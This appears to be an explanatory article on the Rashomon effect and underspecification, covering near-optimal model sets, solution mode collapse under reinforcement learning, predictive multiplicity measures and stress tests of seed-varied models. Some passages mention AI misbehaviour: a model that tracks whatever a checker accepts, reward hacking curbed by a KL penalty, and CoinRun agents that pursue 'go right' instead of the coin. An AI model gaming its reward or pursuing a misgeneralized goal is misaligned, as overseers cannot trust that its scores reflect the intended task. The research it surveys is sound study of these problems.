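# Does stronger optimization narrow or widen the range of equally rewarded behavior in AI models?

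## What it means for behaviors to be equally rewarded

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well on some measure. The measure seldom determines everything about the model. Two models can earn the same score and still answer a particular question differently, or reach the same answer through different internal computations. Statisticians have called this the Rashomon effect since 2001. The effect matters more now that developers train language models hard on measures that many different behaviors satisfy equally well. Whether harder training leaves fewer or more of those behaviors depends on which behaviors one counts and what "harder" means.

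Training either lowers a *loss*, a score that measures error, or raises a *reward*, a score that measures success. Developers also check a model on *held-out data*, examples they kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training examples just by memorizing them.

A language model is usually trained in several stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. *Fine-tuning* is further training, on far less data, that adapts the pretrained model to some purpose. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no example answers. The model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the well-graded attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL, explains that the method is appealing because for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right steps, but a program can check the result, as when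 a code patch either passes its tests or fails them. Researchers call this kind of grade a verifiable reward. It is also an obvious source of ties, since a checker that looks only at the result gives the same grade to every correct way of reaching it.

In RL, the model is called a *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes it as π(a | s), the rule for choosing an action a in a situation s. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the response, and the policy gives each possible response a probability. The *random seed* is the number that fixes the random elements of a training run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, study three of these elements: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network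 during training. In RL, the attempts that the model samples are also random.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman (2001) took the name "Rashomon effect" from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. Breiman's simplest example was an analyst looking for the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 candidates, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error, but each implies a different account of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from fresh random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that an analyst who finds a model that fits well therefore cannot conclude that it generated the data.

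The formal version, as Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives it, collects all the good models into one set:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f, and L* is the lowest loss any model in F achieves. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is how far a model's loss may exceed L* while the model still counts as equally good. If ε is zero, the Rashomon set contains only models that achieve the lowest loss. A large ε also admits noticeably worse models, so a claim about the set's size means little without a value for ε. In one example Parikh cites, more than 1,000 small decision trees for predicting criminal reoffending came within 1% of the best.

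Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a chosen reference model instead of from the best one. They also distinguish models that do well on the available data from models that would do well on average over the population the data came from. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, drop the restriction to loss and allow any list of metrics, each with its own tolerance. Two models count as equivalent only if they match on every metric, so adding a metric can make the requirement stricter but never looser.

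Restating the set for RL takes one change of sign. Let J(π) be the average reward of policy π, and J* the highest average reward that any policy in the class Π attains:

R(ε) = { π in Π : J(π) ≥ J* − ε }

Neither formula measures how different the members are. A set of models that behave almost identically can be much larger than a set of models that constantly disagree. Apicella and colleagues found cases close to this in image and tabular classification, where varying the initial weights often gave smaller Rashomon sets than varying the data order, but more disagreement over individual predictions.

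### A task with six correct answers

A model might be asked to color three points, each linked to the other two, using three available colors so that no linked points match. Exactly six colorings are valid, labeled A to F here. A checker that tests only for validity gives each of them a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. Researchers call such alternatives *solution modes*, meaning distinct correct answers, or distinct routes to an answer, that earn the same reward.

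Suppose two RL runs start from the same model and differ only in their seed. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 50% | 0.50 |
| After run 1 | 95% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1.00 |
| After run 2 | 1% | 95% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1.00 |

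Both runs reach the maximum reward. Each model has narrowed, and the two models have moved apart.

To measure this, it helps to set errors aside. A model that stops giving wrong answers becomes less varied overall, but that loss of variety isn't a problem. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that moving probability from failures to successes is ordinary learning, and that collapse among correct solutions occurs only when the probability *within* the valid successes concentrates on fewer distinct strategies. Differences in wording don't count as different strategies. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards), d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) use a convenient measure, the probability that two correct responses from a model to the same prompt differ in mode.

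For the starting model in the table, the probability of a mismatch between two correct answers is 0.82, close to the maximum of 0.83 for six equal shares. After either training run, it falls to 0.10. When one correct answer comes from each of the two models instead, the probability rises from 0.82 before training, when both are still the same model, to 0.98 afterwards. Training therefore narrowed the range of behavior within each model but widened it across the two.

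How varied the answers are across many runs depends on how often each answer wins. If every run settled completely on one coloring, and each coloring won in proportion to its starting share, the pooled answers would be exactly as varied as the starting model's, but the variety would be between models rather than within each one. If A won every time, the pooled answers would all be the same.

The example's claim that training narrows a model's answers is well supported. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and tracked its answers to a graph-coloring problem that also has six valid solutions. Accuracy rose while a single coloring came to dominate the correct outputs. The support for two runs ending on different answers is more theoretical. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue from an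 idealized model of training that the initial probabilities decide which of several equally rewarded outcomes takes over, and that random initialization or sampling noise breaks exact ties. On that account, a split between A and B is plausible because their starting probabilities, 12% and 11%, are so close. Had A started at 40%, most runs would presumably have ended there. The tendencies that favor one answer before the reward has any effect are called the *prior*, and they can lead separate runs to the same answer even when the reward doesn't favor it.

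At a tolerance of zero, the Rashomon set contains both trained models, a model that gives each coloring one sixth of the time, and every other division of probability among the six colorings, since they all average a reward of 1. Tightening the tolerance excludes only policies that make mistakes. d'Aliberti and colleagues likewise observe that under right-or-wrong rewards in general, concentrating on fewer correct answers earns nothing extra, and they trace the narrowing to the way training updates the policy. The set of behaviors that would earn full reward is therefore not the same as the set that training reaches, and a claim that stronger optimization narrows one is no evidence about the other.

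### Which range is narrow or wide

The first place to look for variety is within a single model, by asking it the same question many times and counting the different correct answers. The term *mode collapse* describes a lack of this variety, in which a policy puts nearly all its probability on one or a few of the modes available to it.

A different comparison holds the training recipe (data, architecture, settings) fixed and changes the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a recipe underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. Testing one model, however thoroughly, can't show how much it differs from others trained with the same recipe.

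Research on cooperation between agents encountered this problem early. In the lever game of *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. One lever pays 0.9 and the rest pay 1.0. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1.0 levers and earn full reward, but they earn nothing when paired with agents from a training run that settled on a different lever. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a similar game in which robots that must avoid each other learn at random to swerve left or right. Robots from the same run always avoid each other, but mixed pairs crash half the time. The problem also occurs with language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a convention that is internally consistent but so arbitrary that another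 agent is unlikely to arrive at it independently.

Models from different developers differ in much more than a seed, which might make their behavior vary more, but they also have design choices in common. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices, such as the seed, from conventional ones, such as a popular architecture adopted without testing the alternatives, and argue that shared conventions make different developers' models behave alike. In the coloring task, similar pretraining text might lead all the models to favor A. d'Aliberti and colleagues provide modest evidence against complete agreement. They compared seven hosted models from five developers by mixing four responses from one model with four from another. All 21 pairings produced more distinct correct solutions than the average of the two models answering alone, by 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem. However, only ten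 pairings produced more than either model alone, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the seed from that of the developers' other differences.

Models can also differ internally in ways that may not show in their outputs. Suppose two models both answer A 95% of the time. One produces valid colorings because its internal workings track validity, and the other does so because its internal workings track whatever the checker will accept. As long as the checker is sound, no reward computed from the answers can distinguish them. A model's *motive* here means whatever inside it determines what it would do if different ways of earning the reward called for different behavior.

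Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give a small, clear example of policies that behave identically but differ internally. Their definition is stricter than Breiman's because it requires the policies to visit the same states and take the same actions while still differing inside. They trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate an optimal driver in a simulated taxi world, then computed each network's complete behavior by formal verification rather than relying on sample drives. Of the 100, 82 behaved identically and completed all five assigned jobs with certainty. These networks weighted their inputs differently, with the fuel level mattering more than the taxi's horizontal position in some and less in others. When five of these policies were tested on seven jobs, one still always finished, two never did, and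 the other two finished with probabilities of 0.94 and about 0.18. A ranking of inputs is very different from a motive, and these networks learned by imitation, without any reward. Still, the experiment shows that policies with hidden differences can behave identically on one task and very differently on a longer one.

### What "stronger optimization" can mean

Optimization pressure is anything that pushes the score higher, and researchers use the phrase for at least five different things. The simplest is more training steps. If run 1 had stopped early, it might have used A 60% of the time and still used the other colorings regularly. More data has a different effect. In ordinary prediction, it rules out models that fitted a small sample by luck, though Parikh notes that it removes only the statistical part of the multiplicity. In the coloring task, training on more graphs would teach the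 model to color graphs without favoring A over B.

A larger model enlarges the class F, which in theory can either grow or shrink the Rashomon set. If the loss threshold is fixed and the larger class includes the old one, the set can only gain members. But if the threshold is set relative to the lowest loss L*, the larger class may contain a better model that lowers L*, and some models that used to qualify then drop out.

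The fourth kind of pressure is a weaker penalty for change. When the reward comes from a learned scoring model, RL usually maximizes the reward minus a cost for moving away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the quantity to maximize as

average of [ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting or reference model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The strength β (beta) sets the price. Its purpose, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward, and some recent recipes leave the penalty out.

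With the penalty, the six answers no longer tie exactly. In the table, a policy that always gives A has a divergence of 2.12 from the starting model, and one that always gives F has 3.00. A policy that drops the errors and keeps the original proportions among the six has 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.21, 0.30 and 0.07 points of reward, respectively, which is enough to favor the varied policy. At β = 0.001 the penalties are nearly zero, and at β = 0 the six answers tie exactly.

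Harder selection means setting a higher standard for what is kept, by taking only the best of many attempts or trained models, or by requiring a smaller ε. It cannot favor run 1 over run 2, because both score 1.00. Adding a requirement is different because it changes the reward itself, and a developer could do it without training any harder. If the checker also required the first point to be red, only two of the six colorings would pass, so the range of fully rewarded behavior would shrink for every model.

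## When the set of near-optimal models shrinks and when it does not

Lowering the tolerance can never add a model to the Rashomon set. A model whose loss is within 1% of the best is also within 2% of it, so the set at 1% sits inside the set at 2%. This holds for any data and any kind of model, as long as the class of models and the score stay fixed, and it is the simplest reason to expect stronger optimization to narrow behavior. But it doesn't guarantee that the set will shrink.

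Moving to a larger model changes the model class, so the argument no longer applies. Models that tie exactly for the best score stay in the set at every tolerance, including zero. Two models can also differ in ways the score does not measure, such as their answers to kinds of questions missing from the test data, and a tighter tolerance does not directly reduce those differences.

Even if its assumptions hold, the argument covers only some measures of variety. As models drop out of the set, the largest disagreement between any two of them cannot rise, but the average disagreement can. Suppose four of five models would approve a loan and one would refuse it. If a tighter tolerance removes three of the approving models, the remaining two are evenly split. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, note that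 one of their measures can also rise as the set shrinks. It is the share of cases on which the dissenting minority of models exceeds a chosen fraction.

### Volume and spread

For a model with adjustable weights, the near-optimal settings form a region in the space of all possible weights. How fast the region's volume falls as the tolerance tightens is a question for singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models with partly redundant weights. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the rule for small tolerances:

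V(ε) ∝ ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ (lambda) is the *learning coefficient*, and m is a whole number that controls a slowly changing logarithmic correction. Ignoring that correction, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ.

Suppose a model has ten weights, and its loss is the sum of their squared distances from their best values. The near-optimal region, where loss is within ε of its minimum, is a ten-dimensional ball of radius √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^5. Halving ε cuts the volume 32-fold. If the loss instead depends on only three of the weights, and the other seven can take any value within some fixed range, the volume is proportional to ε^1.5. Halving ε then cuts the volume only about 2.8-fold. The region narrows to 71% of its former width in the three directions that affect the loss and keeps its full width in the other seven. Ten halvings cut the volume about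 33,000-fold but still don't narrow the region in those seven directions.

The ten-weight ball is what statisticians call a regular model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives λ as half the number of weights when the loss curves upward in every direction around the minimum. In singular models, λ is lower, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that this gives their near-optimal regions more volume. Most models in machine learning are singular, according to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). A near-optimal region can also be a cross rather than a slab, as when the loss is the product of two squared weights. Tightening the tolerance makes the cross's arms thinner but no shorter, and its volume includes the logarithmic correction.

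None of this directly shows how much behavior varies. Parikh points out that swapping the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so a layer of k neurons has k! equivalent arrangements. In some networks, weights in one layer can also grow while those in the next shrink to compensate, which creates a long flat direction along which behavior stays the same. Moving along another flat direction might change the model's answers substantially, but only on inputs that the loss doesn't cover. The volume of the region doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of flat direction.

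### Counting disagreements

The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set, by count or, for continuous weights, by volume. It too measures only the set's size. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of how much models in the set differ in behavior from a baseline model, usually the most accurate one. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with it. Ambiguity is at least as large as discrepancy, and it can be larger because different models can disagree with the baseline on different cases.

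The paper's smallest example has 100 data points in four groups of 25. The correct label is positive when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A linear classifier can only separate positives from negatives with a straight line, so it must get at least one group wrong. Four such classifiers tie for the best accuracy.

| Inputs | Correct label | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
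| 0, 0 | − | − | − | − | + |
| 0, 1 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 1, 1 | − | + | − | − | − |

Each model is right on 75 points, and any two disagree on 50. At a tolerance of zero, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of disagreement. If two models disagree on a case with only one correct label, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model's error rate is R, discrepancy is at most 2R + ε. In the table, R is 25% and ε is zero, so the limit is 50%, which the four models reach.

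As ε goes to zero, the limit on disagreement falls to 2R, so models almost as accurate as the best one can still disagree often if the best one makes many mistakes. Lowering R reduces the limit further. In the example, enlarging the class to include a rule for "exactly one input is 1" would add a perfect model, and at a tolerance of zero every model in the set would then give the same labels on those 100 points. The limit applies only when each case has a single right answer. In the coloring task each case has six, so two perfect models can disagree on every case.

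Near-optimal models trained on real datasets can disagree about many cases. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether US defendants reoffend, Marx and colleagues found that a linear model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that 1% margin an analyst chose.

Ambiguity and discrepancy are not reliable predictors of each other. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) compared models that output risk scores and found the highest discrepancy in a dataset on rearrest but the highest ambiguity in one on sleep apnea. Both measures also changed with the performance metric used to define the set of near-optimal models. In the rearrest data, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people, so an overall figure can hide which groups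 the models disagree about most.

The number of models is also a poor guide to ambiguity. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared 500 decision trees from ordinary training on COMPAS with an exhaustive list of more than two million near-optimal trees. Ambiguity was 0.48 for the 500 trees and 0.52 for the full list.

Ambiguity and discrepancy are calculated from yes-or-no predictions, which loses information when models give probabilities. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) instead uses channel capacity, a measure from information theory of how much information a signal can convey. Here it measures, for one case at a time, how much the prediction could reveal about which model made it. If every model gives the same probabilities, the capacity is zero. If two models are certain of opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, it is one bit. With a cutoff at 50%, models that give probabilities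 of 49% and 51% count as conflicting, but their capacity is almost zero. Models at 51% and 99% don't conflict, yet their capacity is about 0.28 bits.

### Three causes that overlap

Whether a kind of optimization pressure reduces disagreement among near-optimal models depends on the cause of the disagreement. Parikh sorts the causes into three groups. Statistical causes are limited or noisy data, and their effect fades as data accumulates. Structural causes persist however much data of the same type is collected, because the problem itself has several best solutions or because nobody recorded a variable that would distinguish them. Procedural causes are part of the method, including the random starting point, when training stops and any restrictions on the model.

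One of Parikh's examples has two predictors with a correlation of about 0.99. Models that rely on the first, the second or a mixture all predict almost equally well, although they imply different accounts of what drives the outcome. Suppose that the outcome equals the first predictor plus random error, and that both predictors have a variance of 1. A model that uses only the second predictor has a mean squared error 0.02 higher than one that uses only the first. At a tolerance of 0.01, that model is outside the near-optimal set, but a small sample may not show this. The cause is statistical, so more data will remove it, but separating the two predictors' contributions with a given precision takes about 50 times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated.

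Small changes to the example move it into the other groups. If the correlation were exactly 1, the cause would be structural, and no amount of data of the same kind could separate the predictors. Separating them would take an experiment that changed one without the other. The training method can matter too. Parikh notes that the lasso, a form of regression that favors models with few predictors, picks arbitrarily among correlated ones, and that small changes in the sample can switch its choice. The researcher would then see one predictor in one run and the other in the next, and might, with some justification, blame the method, the sample or the problem.

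Whether more data shrinks the set also depends on the tolerance. Parikh's claim that statistical multiplicity vanishes with infinite data holds for models that only look equally good because the sample is small. But at a fixed tolerance of 0.05, the model that uses the second predictor stays in the set however much data is added, because it really is within 0.05 of the best. More data removes it only if the analyst also tightens the tolerance. For a broad class of models, the gap between measured and true error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it takes about four times as much data to justify halving the tolerance.

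An experiment by Frohnapfel and colleagues shows how easily the causes of disagreement between models can be misread. They built artificial data in which half of the test points lay in a region where the labels were effectively random, so equally good models should split evenly there. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, varying only the settings and the seed, and the trees behaved much alike even in that region. When each tree got a fresh sample of 8,000, the trees disagreed as expected. Varying only the training procedure had hidden most of the statistical disagreement, because every tree had learned the same chance patterns in the data.

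Parikh concedes that the causes interact and that separating the optimizer's contribution from the problem's would require knowing what perfect optimization would have found. The division is therefore more useful for listing remedies than for classifying an observed disagreement. More data helps with the statistical part. Better optimization can in principle remove the part that comes from failing to find the best model. Neither helps when several models are equally good on everything the data can show, and choosing between them then requires different data or an added requirement.

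### Why noise leaves more good models

Noise limits how much any score can narrow the set of near-optimal models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy labels lead to large Rashomon ratios, partly through the choices analysts make.

Semenova and colleagues' argument starts with random errors in the labels. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and somebody flips a random 20% of the labels, its measured error rate rises to 26%. The variance of its loss on a single case also rises, from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data. An analyst who notices the gap between the two during validation will usually switch to a simpler class of models. In simulations with decision trees, the researchers found that the tree depth that performed best in validation fell as they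 added noise.

Good models make up a larger fraction of the simpler class. The researchers observed this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under some assumptions. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones.

A larger fraction of a much smaller class can still be fewer models, so this alone doesn't show that noise enlarges the set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) treats the simple models as diverse representatives of the original class, so that many good simple models imply many good models overall. That is reasonable if the simple models are spread widely across the original class.

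Label noise can enlarge the Rashomon set, the set of near-optimal models, even when the model class stays fixed. Semenova and colleagues define *pattern diversity* as the average number of cases on which two distinct sets of predictions from the Rashomon set differ, and they show that it tends to rise with label noise. One possible reason is that noise shrinks the differences between models' error rates. Flipping 20% of the labels at random moves every model's expected error rate toward 50% and reduces the gaps between models by 40%. A model that was 5 percentage points worse than the best is then only 3 points worse, so it enters the set at a tolerance of 4 points.

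Datasets about people are often very noisy. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. A program that checks answers without error removes this noise as a source of multiplicity, but correct answers still tie exactly.

### How much near-optimal models disagree in practice

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement than the theory permits. They used records of about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, which has used a risk-assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. They searched for simple scoring rules with a tolerance of 1%, kept 78 models, and tested them on people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%, though the weights they gave to individual risk factors varied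 widely. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff between the two predictions.

Singh and Castillo also derived a formula for the lowest average agreement possible among a group of models, given their error rates. The study's scoring rules were wrong on about 35% of cases before the search for fairer ones. For 78 models that each have that error rate, the minimum is roughly 54%. The observed agreement was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

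The contrast with COMPAS is smaller than it looks from the 91% figure. If nearly 70% of people get a unanimous prediction, ambiguity is a little over 30%, against 44% for COMPAS at a similar tolerance. Singh and Castillo also required that no risk factor lower a person's score and that error rates be similar across groups. They suggest that these constraints contributed to the agreement, which fits the point that adding requirements can narrow a set of models more than tightening an existing one. Their search also found only some of the models that would qualify, whereas Marx and colleagues designed theirs to find the most extreme conflicts.

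Near-optimal models can disagree more when they forecast time series. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), Albini, Mishra and colleagues trained 19 neural network architectures on 11 datasets, with ten seeds and several settings each, and kept the models within 5% of the lowest validation error. For Bitcoin, 75 of the 173 remaining models predicted that the price would rise over the following week and 98 that it would fall. For Spanish electricity, 98 of 208 models predicted a higher price after 24 hours and 110 a lower one, although all 208 predicted the same general shape for the day's prices.

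On average across the datasets, the most divergent pair of models for each forecast moved in opposite directions on 84% of steps. This figure covers only the most extreme pairs, so it is a poor guide to typical models. At a typical step, about 20% of the models went against the majority.

Albini and colleagues also prove a counterpart to the 2R + ε limit. With squared error, two models in the set can differ on a single forecast by at most 2√(N(L* + ε)), where N is the number of forecasts in the score, L* is the best achievable loss and ε is the tolerance. The limit is loose because it allows for a model concentrating all its error on one forecast. As with the 2R + ε limit, setting ε to zero still leaves room for disagreement unless the best achievable loss is also zero. In the measurements, models disagreed more where the best model's error was higher. With errors expressed relative to a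 naive forecast, the best model's error was 0.14 on US economic indicators and 2.67 on Bitcoin. The average distance between the highest and lowest forecasts was 0.16 on the economic indicators and 7.10 on Bitcoin.

Apicella and colleagues come closest to directly testing the effect of changing only the tolerance. For each combination of dataset, batch size and source of randomness, they trained 100 networks and then varied the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, ambiguity reached about 50%, although the networks were all about 86% accurate. It leveled off at moderate tolerances, so tightening from 3 points at first removed many networks but very little disagreement. On an easier set of clothing images, ambiguity was usually below 20%. The networks also overlapped to about the same degree at every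 tolerance in which parts of an image they relied on most. Since every network for a given dataset learned from the same training images, Frohnapfel and colleagues' results suggest that these ambiguity figures are, if anything, too low.

Much of the disagreement may still be removable with little or no loss of accuracy. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, took the 25 best models on each of four datasets about people, including COMPAS. Their procedure repeatedly finds the two models that disagree most, checks which one does worse on the disputed cases, and shifts its predictions there. It keeps the change only if the model's error on those cases falls. This cut the rate at which pairs of models gave noticeably different probabilities by 91% to 99.8%, while accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% compared with simply averaging the models.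 The 25 models had similar overall scores, but comparing them on particular regions of the same kind of data could often show which of two models was wrong. However, some of the new agreement is built into the method, because each shift moves a model partly toward the correct labels and partly toward the original average of all 25.

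## Models with equal test scores that behave differently on new inputs

Comparing near-optimal models on different parts of the same data can resolve only the disagreements that appear in that data. Two models can agree on every scored input and still follow rules that give different answers on other inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

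dI/dt = b · (S/N) · I − I/D

Here N is the population, S is the number of people still susceptible, b is the transmission rate, and D is the average number of days an infected person stays infectious. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of b − 1/D. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not b and D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, b = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts, and so does b = 0.7 with D = 2. At the peak of the epidemic, 30% of the population would be infected under the first pair of values and 4.5% under the second. More early counts would make the growth rate estimate more precise but wouldn't help distinguish the two pairs. A few counts from later on, when susceptible people start to run out, would distinguish them.

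Models can also fail on new inputs because the training data favor the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict cancer in the training data, so the best-scoring model had to use them. Retraining with a new seed would presumably produce the same flaw. When the problem is underspecification, models trained from different seeds fail to different degrees.

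### Retraining with a new seed

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained many models with the same recipe, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the models scored almost equally on held-out data. They then applied *stress tests*, which check a specific behavior that ordinary held-out data doesn't cover. A stress test might compare subgroups, use a different kind of input, or alter an input in a way that shouldn't change the answer.

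The image recognition experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. It also used 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. One stress test corrupted the ImageNet photographs, for example by pixelating them. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

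| | ImageNet | Pixelated | Altered contrast | Motion blur | Altered brightness | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 10.0 (0.7) | 60.7 (0.3) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 51.5 (0.8) | 72.3 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's ImageNet score did little to predict its accuracy on the corrupted images. On ObjectNet, the 50 ResNets had nearly the same accuracy, yet two of them typically gave different answers for 51% of the photographs, compared with about 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Part of that increase comes from more errors, since two models can give different wrong answers for the same photograph.

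The language experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times. On a task that requires working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences that contained enough information to settle the answer, and measured how closely each model's answers still followed the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to give similar results. More accurate models were hardly more likely to rely on gender stereotypes, which suggests that the task didn't require them.

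A third set of models predicted acute kidney injury from the records of about 700,000 US hospital patients. Fifteen networks, five from each of three designs, with different seeds, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on held-out patients, on a scale where higher is better. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, which lowered the scores and made them vary more. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. In a preliminary test, a network that never saw the time of day did just as well on held-out data, so a developer could have prevented the networks from depending on it without lowering the score.

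D'Amour and colleagues point out that the problem is probably larger than these experiments show, because a new seed changes the training setup very little. Changing the optimizer, batch size or data format might produce many more models with the same score.

### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer changed between runs. On held-out examples, every copy was between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and two copies gave the same label 93% of the time.

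The stress test checked whether the copies assumed that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that uses this shortcut will answer that it does. On examples like this, which swap the subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The training data came from ordinary text, and nobody had designed it to hide the difference between the shortcut and real grammar.

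McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many low points that attract the model about equally. Later evidence supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that handled these examples relatively well and the copies that failed lie in separate basins. Basins are low-loss regions with higher loss between them, so a little more training would probably not move a copy from one group to the other.

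Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose a formal measure for yes-or-no tasks, which they call the degree of underspecification:

vol(H′) / vol(H)

H is the class of models, and vol is volume in weight space. H′ is the largest group of models in which every model has low training and validation loss and any two models give different answers on nearly all inputs from the new distribution. The measure resembles the Rashomon ratio, with the added requirement that the models disagree.

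That requirement is too strict to apply literally. If a task has only two possible answers, three models can't all disagree with one another nearly everywhere, because at least two must agree on each input. In practice, Teney and colleagues use a looser condition, training several models together and penalizing any two that respond to the same small changes in an input. The more models that can fit the data under this penalty, the more underspecified the task. On questions about photographs, they found three models that gave identical answers on most of the data while relying on different parts of the image.

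### Agents that run past the coin

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, where the unintended rule can look like a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

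An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline that ignored the coin collected it in 56%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

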